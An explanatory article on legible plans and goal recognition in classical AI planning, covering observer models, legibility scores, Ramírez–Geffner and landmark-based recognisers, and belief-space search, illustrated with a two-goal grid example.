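# Legible and goal-hiding plans in classical AI planning, and their use for reading software agents

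## What is a legible plan?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a description of a world, a starting situation and a goal, and works out a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Normally it looks for the most efficient sequence. Since the early 2010s, some researchers have also required that a person or program watching the actions be able to tell, early on, which goal they serve. A plan that meets this requirement is called a legible plan, or a "transparent" one in some papers. The same methods can be reversed to hide a goal, which planning researchers call goal obfuscation.

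### Planning problems and observers

Most of this work starts from classical planning, which assumes a world of discrete, fully known states where every action has fixed preconditions, effects and cost. In the notation of Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a planning problem is a tuple $\langle F, A, I, G, C\rangle$:

- $F$ is a set of facts, each true or false. A state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment.
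- $A$ is the set of actions. Each action $a$ has preconditions $\text{pre}(a)$, facts it makes true, $\text{adds}(a)$, and facts it makes false, $\text{dels}(a)$.
- $I$ is the starting state.
- $G$ is the goal, a set of facts that must hold at the end. Facts outside $G$ can take any value.
- $C$ gives each action a positive cost.

The agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ only if $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and the next state is $(s \setminus \text{dels}(a)) \cup \text{adds}(a)$. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from $I$ to a state where $G$ holds. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is optimal if no other plan for the same goal costs less. Nothing happens by chance, so the planner can compute the final state before the agent acts.

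Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a standard text format from 1998. A PDDL domain lists the kinds of facts and actions, and a separate problem description adds the starting state and the goal. Changing the goal therefore means changing a line or two, and any planner that reads PDDL can solve the new problem. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) relies on this to produce legible plans with existing planners instead of a special one.

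Legibility also requires a list of candidate goals, from which the observer tries to identify the true one, and an observer model, which is the planner's assumption about how the observer forms beliefs about the goal from the actions seen so far. The planner's model of the domain may differ from the observer's. Persiani and Hellström point out that legibility depends on the model the observer attributes to the robot, which the planner can only estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the robot can produce a plan that it calculates to be legible but that confuses the observer.

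### A grid with two goals

In a small example, an agent stands at S, the cell (0,0) of an open grid, and can move left, right, up or down at a cost of 1 per move. The candidate goals are A at (-2,4) and B at (2,4).

```
 y=4    .  A  .  .  .  B  .
 y=3    .  .  .  .  .  .  .
 y=2    .  .  .  .  .  .  .
 y=1    .  .  .  .  .  .  .
 y=0    .  .  .  S  .  .  .
   x=  -3 -2 -1  0  1  2  3
```

There is one fact per cell, "the agent is at (x,y)". Moving left from the start has the precondition "at (0,0)", deletes that fact and adds "at (-1,0)". The shortest route to A takes two moves left and four moves up, in any order, so there are 15 optimal plans of six moves each. B is the mirror image of A and is also six moves away.

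Suppose the true goal is A. If the agent goes left first, it can still reach A in 6 moves total, but reaching B would now take 7 more moves, or 8 in total. An observer who expects no wasted moves can rule out B after one action. If the agent instead goes up four times, it reaches (0,4), which is two moves from either goal, and the observer can't tell which goal it is pursuing until the fifth action. A planner that minimizes only the number of moves ranks the two plans equally.

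On this grid, a plan can be legible without being less efficient. But Persiani and Hellström found across several standard PDDL domains that legibility generally trades off against efficiency, and that some domains leave much more room for legibility than others.

### From robot arms to a score

The idea of legibility came from robotics. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) studied how people interpret a moving robot. It started from the principle of rational action, a finding from psychology that people expect an agent to pursue its goal efficiently. People can use that expectation to predict the motion when they know the goal, or to infer the goal from the motion they see. The paper's experiments showed that making a motion easier to predict can conflict with making its goal easier to infer. When a robot hand reaches for one of two neighbouring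 objects, a person who knows the target expects the direct path, but for much of the way the hand could be heading for either object. A path that swings out to the side, away from the wrong object, is longer but lets an observer identify the target sooner.

Dragan's legibility score puts a number on "sooner". It is the average, over the duration of the motion, of the probability the observer gives the true goal, with early moments weighted more heavily than late ones:

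$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \xi_{0 \to t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}, \qquad f(t) = T - t$$

Here $\xi$ is the whole motion, $T$ its duration, $G^*$ the true goal and $\xi_{0 \to t}$ the part visible up to time $t$. A motion that made the observer certain of the true goal from the first instant would score 1. The formula does not specify how to calculate the probability $P$, which is the task of goal inference. Some later work drops the averaging. For example, *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025), on legible behaviour in teams, describes the legibility of an action as the probability a person assigns to one objective after watching a snippet of behaviour.

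Plans come in steps, so the integral becomes a sum. Persiani and Hellström define

$$\hat{n}\text{-legibility}(\pi, g) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \cdot \text{legibility}(\pi_{1..i}, g), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

where $\pi_{1..i}$ is the first $i$ actions of the plan. The legibility of each opening stretch measures how close the observer's beliefs are to certainty about the true goal $g$. If one takes the closeness to be just the probability of $g$, this is a step-by-step version of Dragan's score.

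The weights matter a good deal. Dragan's $T - t$, applied after each move of a six-move plan, gives weights of 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15, 1/15 and 0. The first four moves carry 14/15 of the total, and the up-first plan leaves both goals open during exactly those moves. If all the weight were on the last step, the two plans would score the same, because an agent standing on A has revealed its goal whichever route it took.

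The score does not penalise long detours, even though they can confuse people. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how far the motion may stray from what the observer would expect. In its studies with novice users, legibility rose as the robot exaggerated its motion within that limit. Beyond the limit, users found the motion confusing and became less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

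### Legible, predictable and explicable

By the late 2010s, researchers had several terms for behaviour that people can make sense of, and different groups used them differently. *Explicability?*, a survey by Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2019), classifies the terms by what the observer is unsure about. A legible plan reduces doubt about the agent's goal. A predictable plan reduces doubt about the agent's next actions when the observer already knows the goal. An explicable plan is close to what an observer who knows the goal expected the agent to do.

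*Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, by Fisac, Liu and colleagues, illustrates the difference between legibility and predictability with a household robot that picks up a knife. Legibility lets the robot's owner infer that it is about to slice vegetables, while predictability lets the owner foresee the order in which it will slice them.

Sreedharan and colleagues turn the three notions into scores. Explicability falls as the plan gets further from the nearest plan the observer expects. Legibility falls as ambiguity grows among the possibilities that still fit the behaviour, measured for instance by the number of goals left. Predictability falls as the observer sees more ways the plan could continue. On the grid, these quantities can be counted. The table covers four plans for goal A and assumes the observer expects agents to take a shortest route.

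| Plan for A | Cost | Goals still on a shortest route after move 1 | Shortest ways to finish at A after move 2 | Matches expectation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left 2, up 4 | 6 | A | 1 | yes |
| left 1, up 4, left 1 | 6 | A | 4 | yes |
| up 4, left 2 | 6 | A and B | 6 | yes |
| left 3, up 4, right 1 | 8 | A | 1, which the agent does not take | no |

The plan that goes left twice and then up is legible, predictable and explicable. If the agent instead goes left once, up four times and then left again, the observer learns the goal at once but cannot tell until the fifth move when the second left will come, so the plan is legible but not very predictable. Going up four times and then left twice is briefly predictable without being legible. After the fourth move, an observer who knows the goal is A can name the two remaining moves, but one who does not know the goal still has two candidates until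 the fifth move. All three plans are explicable.

The last plan overshoots. After three moves left, the agent is on course to waste 2 moves if it wants A and 6 if it wants B, so A is still a much better guess. The plan is therefore legible to an observer who allows for some inefficiency, but it is not explicable, and it makes the agent's next move hard to predict.

A plan can also be predictable but inexplicable. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot that cannot move backwards and has an arm sticking out, which might hit a wall on the direct route, so the robot goes around. An observer who does not take the arm into account sees a pointless detour, but after the first step the robot has only one way to continue. The detour is inexplicable because the observer's model of the robot differs from the robot's own, and knowing the goal does not remove that difference.

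Not everyone uses these definitions. Some earlier work measured explicability by asking whether people could attach task labels to the actions in a plan. Chakraborti and colleagues object that a person may be able to label every action and still not have expected the plan, which seems right. They found that the literature defines legibility consistently, though it is sometimes called "transparent planning". More recent work, such as *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), treats all three properties within one framework, in which the planner's reward depends on what the observer believes, and choosing a property means choosing a reward.

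### Agents that ignore the observer and agents that do not

Goal recognition is the observer's task of inferring which candidate goal an agent is pursuing from some or all of its actions. The conference tutorial *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)* (Mirsky, Keren and Geib, 2026) distinguishes it from plan recognition by its output. Goal recognition returns a label, perhaps with a probability, while plan recognition returns a structure of tasks done and still to do.

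How much an observer can infer from an action depends on whether the agent cares about being watched. Kautz, in *Plan Recognition*, distinguishes two cases, using terms he credits to Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1981). In "keyhole" recognition, the agent acts as if nobody were watching. In "intended" recognition, the observer can assume that the agent arranges its actions to make its intentions clear.

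The actions alone may not show which case applies. On the grid, 5 of the 15 optimal plans for A begin with a move to the left. An agent that ignored the observer and picked one of the 15 at random would reveal its goal on the first move a third of the time.

Legible planning falls somewhere between the two cases. *Action Selection for Transparent Planning* (MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2018) explicitly drops the keyhole assumption for the acting agent, which knows about the observer and may leave the efficient route, or stop pursuing its goal for a while, to change what the observer believes. But the observers in the paper's model still run ordinary recognition methods, which judge actions by how well they fit a plan for each goal and don't account for signalling. A person who realised that the agent was trying to be understood might interpret its actions quite differently.

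### Why not just say it?

MacNally and colleagues give several reasons why announcing a goal may not be the simplest way for an agent to make it known. Speech and screens need a protocol that both sides fully understand, and differences in training, language and culture get in the way. Communicating through action needs only a shared sense of what natural behaviour looks like. They cite experiments in which an adult repeatedly bumps into a closed cupboard to show a toddler, too young to follow speech, that something has to go inside. Also, one person supervising a team of robots could not follow them all if each announced its intentions aloud. People already communicate their intentions through action. For example, someone walking towards another person in a corridor moves to one side early, usually without speaking.

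Fisac and colleagues add that explicit channels such as speech may be undesirable outdoors or in a busy factory, and that people draw conclusions from actions anyway. The last point seems the strongest of these, since it holds even where speech works well. A robot that announces one goal while appearing to head for another may still confuse people.

Conveying a plan through actions is not generally better than announcing it. Chakraborti and colleagues regard legible behaviour as implicit signalling for settings where communication is undesirable, and note that announcing actions in advance, for example through a mixed-reality display, can help considerably. *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) describes a planner that can use both actions and messages. A self-driving car facing an oncoming vehicle at an obstacle can show that it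 will yield by slowing down and drifting to the right, or by flashing its headlights, and the planner weighs the cost of the message against its benefit.

Movement and messages can also each count against goals that the other leaves plausible. In one of their maze examples, an agent heads for goal C, one of five. Its movement makes B and D seem less likely to the observer but leaves A, C and E equally likely. The message "green" then counts against E, and the message "square" against A. If the agent had sent "green" at the start, the observer would still have considered D, which is also green, so the agent first moves in a way that makes D seem less likely.

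## How does an observer work out a goal from actions?

Computing any legibility score requires the probability that an observer assigns to the true goal after each action. Older goal recognition programs compared the observed actions with a plan library, a collection of known ways to reach each goal. The library has to include every plan the agent might follow, but even the small grid has 15 shortest routes to each goal and an unlimited number of longer ones.

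Since 2009, many recognisers have used a planner instead. The observer has a description of the domain, the starting state and the candidate goals. For each goal, the planner computes how closely the observed actions match an efficient way of reaching it. An action that is a detour on the way to goal B but not on the way to goal A is evidence for A.

This approach can still use what plan libraries contain. In *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing*, Ramírez and Geffner (2016) show how to translate a plan library into a planning domain, which makes library matching a special case. Planners also cope better with an agent that pursues two goals at once, because they can treat the two as one larger goal. With a library, it is often unclear how to combine the stored plans for the two goals. However, the planning approach requires an accurate model of what every action does and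 costs.

### Keeping only the goals that fit an optimal plan

The first of these recognisers, from *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009), assumes a perfectly efficient agent. It discards a candidate goal unless at least one optimal plan for that goal contains the observed actions in the order seen, possibly with other actions in between. For example, the plan a, b, c, d, e, a fits the observations b, d, a but not b, d, c, because c doesn't occur after d in the plan.

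Planners accept goals, not observations, so the method turns the observations into extra goals:

1. For each observed action $a$, add a new fact $p_a$, false at the start, which records that the action has happened in its proper place.
2. Add a copy of $a$ that has the same preconditions and effects but also makes $p_a$ true.
3. If action $b$ came just before $a$ in the observations, make $p_b$ a precondition of the copy of $a$.
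4. Add all the new facts to the goal.

If an action appears twice in the observations, each occurrence gets its own name. Any plan for the enlarged goal must now include the observed actions in order. Write $c(G)$ for the cost of the cheapest plan for goal $G$, and $c(G,O)$ for the cost of the cheapest plan for $G$ that contains the observations $O$. The recogniser keeps $G$ exactly when

$$c(G,O) = c(G).$$

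On the grid, the shortest routes to A and B each take 6 moves. If the agent first moves left, the shortest route to B takes 8 moves in total, while the shortest route to A still takes 6, so the recogniser keeps only A as a possible goal. If the agent first moves up, the recogniser keeps both.

The method returns a set of goals without probabilities. MacNally and colleagues represent the set with a likelihood of 1 for each goal that passes the test and 0 for each goal that fails. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the observer assigns goal A a probability of 1 after the move left and 0.5 after the move up.

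The test can separate similar goals. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The shortest plan for each word takes 14 actions. Only "tray" has a 14-action plan that includes the three observed actions, so it is the only goal left.

Finding exact optimal costs is slow. The program first solves the problem for $G$ alone, then searches for a plan of the same cost that also contains the observations, dropping any partial plan that exceeds that cost. Even so, problems with about 20 candidate words averaged roughly 1,200 to 1,400 seconds each. A rough estimate that ignores everything actions make false and requires no search took under 0.4 seconds. It agreed with the exact answer 76% of the time when the observer saw a tenth of the actions and 94% when it saw all of them. In a navigation domain, the two methods agreed completely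 once the observer had seen 30% of the actions.

The method's main weakness is that a single wasted move can make it rule out the true goal. If the agent on the grid moves left, back to the start and left again, it can no longer reach either goal in six moves, so the recogniser rejects both.

### Turning costs into probabilities

A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no test with probabilities. They used Bayes' rule, which combines how likely each goal was beforehand with how well it predicts the observations:

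$$P(G \mid O) = \alpha\, P(O \mid G)\, P(G).$$

$P(G)$ is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer sees any action. $P(O \mid G)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the observations if $G$ is the goal. The result, $P(G \mid O)$, is the posterior, and the constant $\alpha$ makes the posteriors of all the goals add up to 1.

To get the likelihood, the method compares two plans for each goal, the cheapest one that contains the observations and the cheapest one that does not. Write $c(G,\neg O)$ for the cost of the plan without them. The likelihood of seeing $O$ is proportional to $\exp(-\beta\, c(G,O))$, and the likelihood of not seeing it is proportional to $\exp(-\beta\, c(G,\neg O))$. The two must add up to 1, which gives

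$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(\beta\Delta)}, \qquad \Delta = c(G,O) - c(G,\neg O).$$

The more extra cost the observed actions add to reaching a goal, the less likely that goal becomes. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the observer expects the agent to be efficient. MacNally and colleagues print a minus sign in front of $\beta\Delta$, which would make a goal more likely as the extra cost rises. The original paper gives the odds of seeing the observations as $\exp(-\beta\Delta)$, which leads to the formula above.

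The new method also encodes observations more simply, without adding copies of actions. Each observation gets a new fact. The first observed action makes its fact true, and each later one makes its fact true only if the preceding observation's fact is already true.Solving the problem with the last fact as an added goal gives plans that contain the observations, and solving it with that fact's negation instead gives plans that do not. Any standard planner can solve both problems without modification.

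After one move left on the grid, $\Delta$ is 0 for A, because a six-move plan exists with or without that move. For B, it is $8-6=2$. With $\beta=1$, the likelihoods are

$$P(O\mid A)=\frac{1}{1+e^0}=0.5, \qquad P(O\mid B)=\frac{1}{1+e^2}\approx 0.119,$$

and with equal priors, the posterior for A is $0.5/(0.5+0.119)\approx 0.81$. After one move up, $\Delta$ is 0 for both goals and each gets 0.5.

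The figure of 0.81 depends heavily on $\beta$ and on the observer's initial probabilities. With $\beta=0.1$, it falls to 0.53, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches 1, the value given by the 2009 method. If the observer had initially given B a probability of 0.8, one move to the left would raise the probability of A only to 0.51, even with $\beta=1$.

The method can follow an agent that wanders, because wasted moves no longer rule out a goal. In the paper's main example, an agent on an 11-by-11 grid takes an inefficient path to goal E, one of six candidates. The complete path fits no optimal plan for any candidate, so the 2009 method would reject all six. The probabilistic method gives the highest probabilities to A, B and C for the first three steps, to C and D after step 7, and to E after step 11.

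### Why compare with a plan that avoids the observations?

Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 paper suggested a seemingly simpler way to weight goals, which is to compare the cost of the observations with the cost of the cheapest plan overall, $c(G)$. The two measures differ when one goal requires an action and another only allows it.

Suppose we add a third goal M at (0,4), straight above the start, and the agent moves up. All three goals have an optimal plan that begins this way, so measuring against $c(G)$ gives each a posterior of one third. But an agent can reach M in four moves only if it starts by moving up. The lowest-cost plan for M without that first move costs 6, so $\Delta=4-6=-2$ and the likelihood is 0.88, compared with 0.5 for A and B. The posterior is then 0.47 for M and 0.27 each for A and B. This seems right, since an agent heading for A or B could just as well have started sideways.

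*Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) reports that the two versions rank goals differently only in this kind of case, where the observed actions are optimal for several goals and are the only optimal way to reach one of them. The simpler version needs less computation when the observer updates after every action, because $c(G)$ never changes. For two goals and a six-move plan, the planner solves 14 problems instead of 24.

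Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that the 2010 formula uses only the lowest-cost plan on each side of the comparison, without accounting for how many plans share that cost. Suppose another candidate goal, at (-2,1), has three shortest routes, two of which start with a move left. Only 5 of A's 15 shortest routes start that way. If the agent picks at random among shortest routes, it is twice as likely to start with a move left when heading for (-2,1) as when heading for A, yet the formula gives both goals a likelihood of 0.5. The approximation works best when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and the lowest-cost plans on the two sides differ in cost.

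With the original formula, the planner has to solve two problems per goal each time the observer updates, so 20 goals require solving 40 problems. In the paper's word-spelling problems, an optimal planner took between about 1,200 and 2,100 seconds on average, while a greedy planner that stopped at the first plan it found took about 53. The greedy planner was nearly as accurate in several other domains, but not in this one. The optimal planner always placed the true word among the most likely, while the greedy planner never did when given a tenth of the actions and did so 73% of the time when given all of them. Small errors in plan cost can evidently reduce accuracy a lot when the goals share most of their actions.

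The results were better in a domain where a hacker attacks a set of servers. The experimenters built this domain by hand from an existing plan library, with 15 candidate goals on average. With a tenth of the actions observed, the optimal planner always ranked the true goal among the most likely, a group that averaged 1.8 goals. The optimal planner took 26 seconds, and the greedy planner took under 4.

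### Comparing costs as a ratio

Persiani and Hellström divide the costs instead of subtracting them. Their observer gives each goal a rationality score

$$R(O,G)=\frac{c(G)}{c(G,O)},$$

which is 1 when the observations fit an optimal plan and falls towards 0 as they become more wasteful. The likelihood is proportional to $\exp(R/\tau)$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls how much weight a difference in scores carries.

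After one move left, A scores $6/6=1$ and B scores $6/8=0.75$. The posterior for A is $e^4/(e^4+e^3)\approx 0.73$ at a temperature of 0.25 and about 0.56 at a temperature of 1. After one move up, both goals score 1 and the posterior is again 0.5.

The same detour lowers a ratio more for a near goal than for a distant one. Two wasted moves reduce the score to 0.5 for a goal two moves away, but only to 0.75 for a goal six moves away. Masters and Sardina found that this biases a motion-planning recogniser that uses the same ratio. As an agent keeps wasting effort without favouring any goal, the most distant goal eventually becomes the most probable. Persiani and Hellström's observer also ranks goals by that ratio, so with equal priors it should have the same bias. The bias does not show on the grid because A and B are equally far away.

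### Counting landmarks

Running a planner for every possible goal can take too long when an observer needs an answer while the agent is still acting. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, avoid this by using landmarks, which are facts or actions that every plan for a goal must include. For example, every plan to deliver a parcel by plane must include getting it to an airport.

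Finding every landmark is as hard as planning itself, so the method looks only for those it can find quickly. It works backwards from the goal. If all the actions that achieve a necessary fact share a precondition, that precondition is a possible landmark. To check it, the program removes the actions that would make it true and tests whether the goal is still reachable in a simplified domain where actions never make facts false. If the goal can't be reached even in this simplified domain, the fact is a landmark. The program does this once per goal and afterwards only needs to check off landmarks as the agent achieves them.

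Pereira and colleagues offer two scores. Goal completion takes each fact $g$ in the goal $G$, finds the share of its landmarks that the agent has achieved, and averages these shares:

$$h_{gc}(G)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\frac{\text{landmarks achieved for } g}{\text{landmarks required for } g}.$$

The uniqueness score gives more weight to landmarks that few candidate goals share. A landmark that belongs to $k$ of the candidate goals has weight $1/k$. A goal's score is the total weight of its achieved landmarks divided by the total weight of all its landmarks.

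In a worked example, the candidates are towers of blocks spelling RED, BED and SAD. The agent lifts E off A and places it on D. RED requires four facts:

| Fact required for RED | Landmarks achieved |
|---|---|
| nothing on top of R | 1 of 1 |
| E on D | 3 of 3 |
| R on E | 1 of 3 |
| D on the table | 1 of 3 |

RED's average is 0.67, higher than SAD's 0.58 and BED's 0.54. With the uniqueness score, RED gets 0.58, SAD 0.44 and BED 0.42. These scores measure progress and are not probabilities, although MacNally and colleagues turn a related landmark count into a likelihood to use with Bayes' rule.

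In experiments on 15 domains, finding the landmarks and computing the scores took at most about 0.7 seconds, compared with up to about 25 seconds for the fast, approximate version of the 2009 method and up to about 1,200 for the 2010 method. When the landmark method also returned every goal within 20 percentage points of the top score, it was more accurate than nearly all the alternatives, though it sometimes returned more goals.

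Pereira and colleagues also used landmarks to discard unlikely goals before running the older recognisers. This made them much faster, but it sometimes discarded the true goal.

The landmark scores work least well when the observer has seen few actions. With 30% of the actions or less, they were about as accurate as the other methods or less accurate in all but two domains, both with few candidate goals. The paper proves that if no candidate goal is part of another, the true goal ranks first, possibly tied, once the observer has seen a complete plan. But legibility depends on how soon the true goal outranks the others, which the proof does not cover.

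The grid is an extreme case. The agent can avoid any single cell between the start and A, so the only single-fact landmarks for A are being at the start and being at A. The same is true of B. Both goals have a completion score of 0.5 at the start, and they stay tied on any route until the agent arrives. If a wall forced the agent through one doorway to reach A, the doorway would be another landmark for the method to count.

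In the 2010 method, if the agent has to pass through the same doorway to reach A, no plan for A avoids that action and $c(A,\neg O)$ is infinite. The formula can handle this, since the likelihood becomes 1, but MacNally and colleagues note that observed landmarks can make the planner take much longer.

### When the agent is inefficient

All the planner-based methods assume that the agent is more or less efficient. Masters and Sardina proved that the 2010 method can assign a higher probability to a goal as the agent's behaviour becomes more erratic, although one would expect an observer to become less sure. If a sequence of actions adds the same extra cost for every goal, the method raises the probability of whichever goal was already the most probable.

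In the grid, A has a posterior of 0.81 after one move left. If the agent then steps back to the start and moves left again, it has wasted two moves whichever goal it is pursuing, so $\Delta$ rises from 0 to 2 for A and from 2 to 4 for B. The likelihoods fall to 0.119 and 0.018, and the posterior for A rises to 0.87, even though nothing the agent did in the loop favoured A over B. Another such loop raises the posterior to 0.88.

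This happens because of the 1 in the denominator of $1/(1+\exp(\beta\Delta))$. When $\Delta$ is small, the 1 lowers the leading goal's likelihood much more than the others'. As $\Delta$ grows for every goal, the 1 becomes negligible and the leading goal's advantage increases.

Masters and Sardina's correction has two parts. They drop the 1, so that each goal's likelihood is proportional to $\exp(-\beta\Delta)$, and they let $\beta$ depend on how efficient the agent has been:

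$$\beta=\left(\max_{G}\frac{c(G)}{c(G,O)}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

The expression in brackets is the agent's efficiency, measured against the goal for which its actions are most efficient. It is 1 if the actions are optimal for at least one goal, and lower otherwise. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly the observer loses confidence. The ranking of the goals is the same as in the 2010 method.

With $\gamma=2$, A's probability is 0.88 after one move left, 0.75 after one loop and 0.67 after two. In the paper's own example, an agent sets off efficiently towards one of three goals and then keeps circling back to the same cell. With $\beta=0.1$, the probability of that goal rises from 0.42 on the first visit to 0.48 on the tenth under the 2010 method. Under the corrected formula, it falls from 0.98 to 0.34, close to an even split between the three goals.

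The correction also reduces sudden swings in the goal probabilities. When an agent zigzagged between goals, the 2010 method with $\beta=1$ gave one goal a probability of 0.98 and later gave a different goal more than 0.99. The corrected probabilities were 0.63 and 0.60.

The table gives the probability of A on the grid for each method, with $\beta=1$ for the 2010 method, a temperature of 0.25 for the cost ratio, and $\gamma=2$ for the correction.

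| Observer | Up | Left | Left twice | Left three times | Left, back, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramírez and Geffner, 2009 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | rejects both | rejects both |
| Ramírez and Geffner, 2010 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Persiani and Hellström | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Masters and Sardina | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The third move left overshoots A's column. The 2010 observer considers A slightly more likely after this exaggeration, because it takes the agent even further out of its way if the goal is B. The cost-ratio and corrected observers consider A less likely, because the agent is no longer efficient for either goal. A planner trying to be legible would therefore overshoot only for the 2010 observer. Dragan and Srinivasa found that too much exaggeration made people less confident, which fits the cost-ratio and corrected observers better,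 though their finding came from robot arms rather than grids.

The correction treats old mistakes the same as new ones, so an agent that wanders at first and then heads straight for its goal still has those early wasted steps counted against it. Masters and Sardina leave open how the observer should regain confidence.

### Learning the agent's habits

Lowering confidence makes sense when behaviour is erratic, but some inefficient behaviour follows a pattern that an observer could learn. An agent can also have habits that don't make it less efficient. Suppose the agent on the grid always starts upwards when heading for A and to the right when heading for B. A first move up then shows that the goal is A, yet every method in the table gives 0.5.

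*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) learns such habits from examples. For each candidate goal, it trains a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state, to imitate demonstrations of the agent pursuing that goal. It then recognises a goal without using a planner, by comparing the observed actions with those each policy would have chosen in the same states and selecting the goal with the smallest average squared difference.

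For example, a person may like to walk to the grocery shop through a park to the north, although going east first is just as quick. When this person leaves home and heads east, an observer who considers only efficiency cannot tell whether they are going to the shop or to work. An observer who knows they like the park would guess that they are going to work.

The researchers recreated this situation in a 9-by-9 grid with two goals. All three versions of GRAIL, which differ in how they learn to imitate, identified the goal perfectly after seeing 20% to 40% of the path. A recogniser that had learned efficient behaviour by trial and error got an F1 score of 0.3 to 0.5, no better than chance. F1 combines the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.

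GRAIL also did better in most tests with inefficient behaviour, where the agent made needless turns. With six goals and 30% of the path visible, its simplest version scored 0.84 and the trial-and-error recogniser 0.57. The gain was typically 0.1 to 0.3, but with two goals and only 10% of the path visible, the trial-and-error recogniser was slightly ahead. In a simulated robot-arm task with random movement noise, GRAIL scored up to 0.4 higher than another learned recogniser. When the agent was fully efficient, GRAIL's advantage on the grid mostly disappeared, and the trial-and-error recogniser generally did better with two or four goals.

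These comparisons probably favour GRAIL. The experimenters designed the habits, and GRAIL learned from demonstrations that had the same habits as the test paths, while the trial-and-error recogniser had no access to them. The results show that knowing an agent's habits can help a great deal, but they don't show how well GRAIL would work with an agent whose habits change. Elhadad and colleagues also compared GRAIL only with other learned recognisers, not with planner-based ones, so the size of its advantage over those is unknown.

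The main practical limit is the need for demonstrations. On the grid, GRAIL's simplest version trained in about 5 seconds per goal from seven demonstrations, but the robot arm needed 150 demonstrations per goal. Each new goal requires more demonstrations and another policy, whereas a planner-based recogniser needs only a new line in the problem description. The experiments did not test what happens when the environment changes.

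## How does a planner reveal its goal early?

A planner with a model of the observer can calculate, before the agent moves, what the observer will believe after each step of a plan. It can then favour plans that make the true goal look likely early. In classical planning with an observer who sees every action, MacNally and colleagues do this by searching for actions that change the observer's beliefs, while Persiani and Hellström generate many complete plans for the goal and pick the most legible one.

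### Free legibility and paid legibility

On the grid from the first section, an agent heading for A can go left twice and then up four times, or up four times and then left twice. The table gives the probability that Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 observer assigns to A after each move, with $\beta=1$ and equal priors.

| Plan for A | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 | Move 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
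| left 2, up 4 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| up 4, left 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.63 |

Both plans take six moves, so choosing the better one raises the average from 0.63 to 0.94 without making the plan longer.

Raising the average above 0.94 takes extra moves. If the agent goes left three times, up four times and then right once, the average rises by less than 0.02, to 0.96, but the plan takes eight moves instead of six.

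The gain is small because the evidence the agent can give is limited. A and B are four moves apart, so no position is more than four moves closer to A than to B. Under the 2010 formula, A's likelihood is therefore at most $e^4$ times B's, and the posterior for A can't exceed $1/(1+e^{-4})\approx 0.982$, however long the plan is.

In some domains, an agent cannot reveal its goal early, even with a longer plan. Suppose walls forced the agent up a corridor from the start to (0,4) before it could turn. Every plan for A would then begin with the same four moves as some plan for B, and going back and forth in the corridor would not help the observer tell the goals apart.

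### Searching over the observer's beliefs

In an ordinary search, each node is a state of the world. MacNally and colleagues also include in each node the probabilities that the observer currently gives to the candidate goals, because these depend on how the agent reached that state. For an agent at (-1,0), the 2010 observer gives the agent's true goal a probability of 0.81 if the agent came straight from the start, and 0.87 if it went left, back and left again. Miura and Zilberstein show that, in their more general model, this dependence on history makes planning intractable in the worst case.

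MacNally and colleagues first describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for acting without knowing the full state. The hidden part of the state is the goal that the observer thinks the agent is pursuing. The observer never responds, so the agent learns nothing about that goal while acting. But it can use a recogniser to predict exactly how each action will change the assumed observer's beliefs, which turns the problem into an ordinary search without chance events.

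The search looks for a sequence of actions after which the true goal $G^*$ leads every rival by at least $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of candidate goals:

$$P(G^*\mid O)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{n}+\max_{G'\neq G^*}P(G'\mid O).$$

With two goals, this means a probability of at least 0.75. On the grid, one move left is enough, while the plan that starts by moving up needs five moves. A simpler rule, that no rival be more likely than the true goal, would be met before the agent acted if the priors were equal.

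The rule becomes much easier to satisfy as the number of goals grows. With 20 goals, if the other 19 are equally likely, the true goal needs a probability of only 0.0975, so the observer could still think it about 90% likely that the agent wants something else. The planner may therefore stop when the true goal is the most likely one but still improbable.

To compare sequences, the planner calculates the average reward per step of each one. The reward for a belief is minus the straight-line distance from its probabilities to certainty, where the true goal has probability 1 and the others 0. On the grid, this distance is 0.71 before the agent moves, 0.27 after one move left and still 0.71 after one move up. The reward does not include action costs or the remaining distance to the goal.

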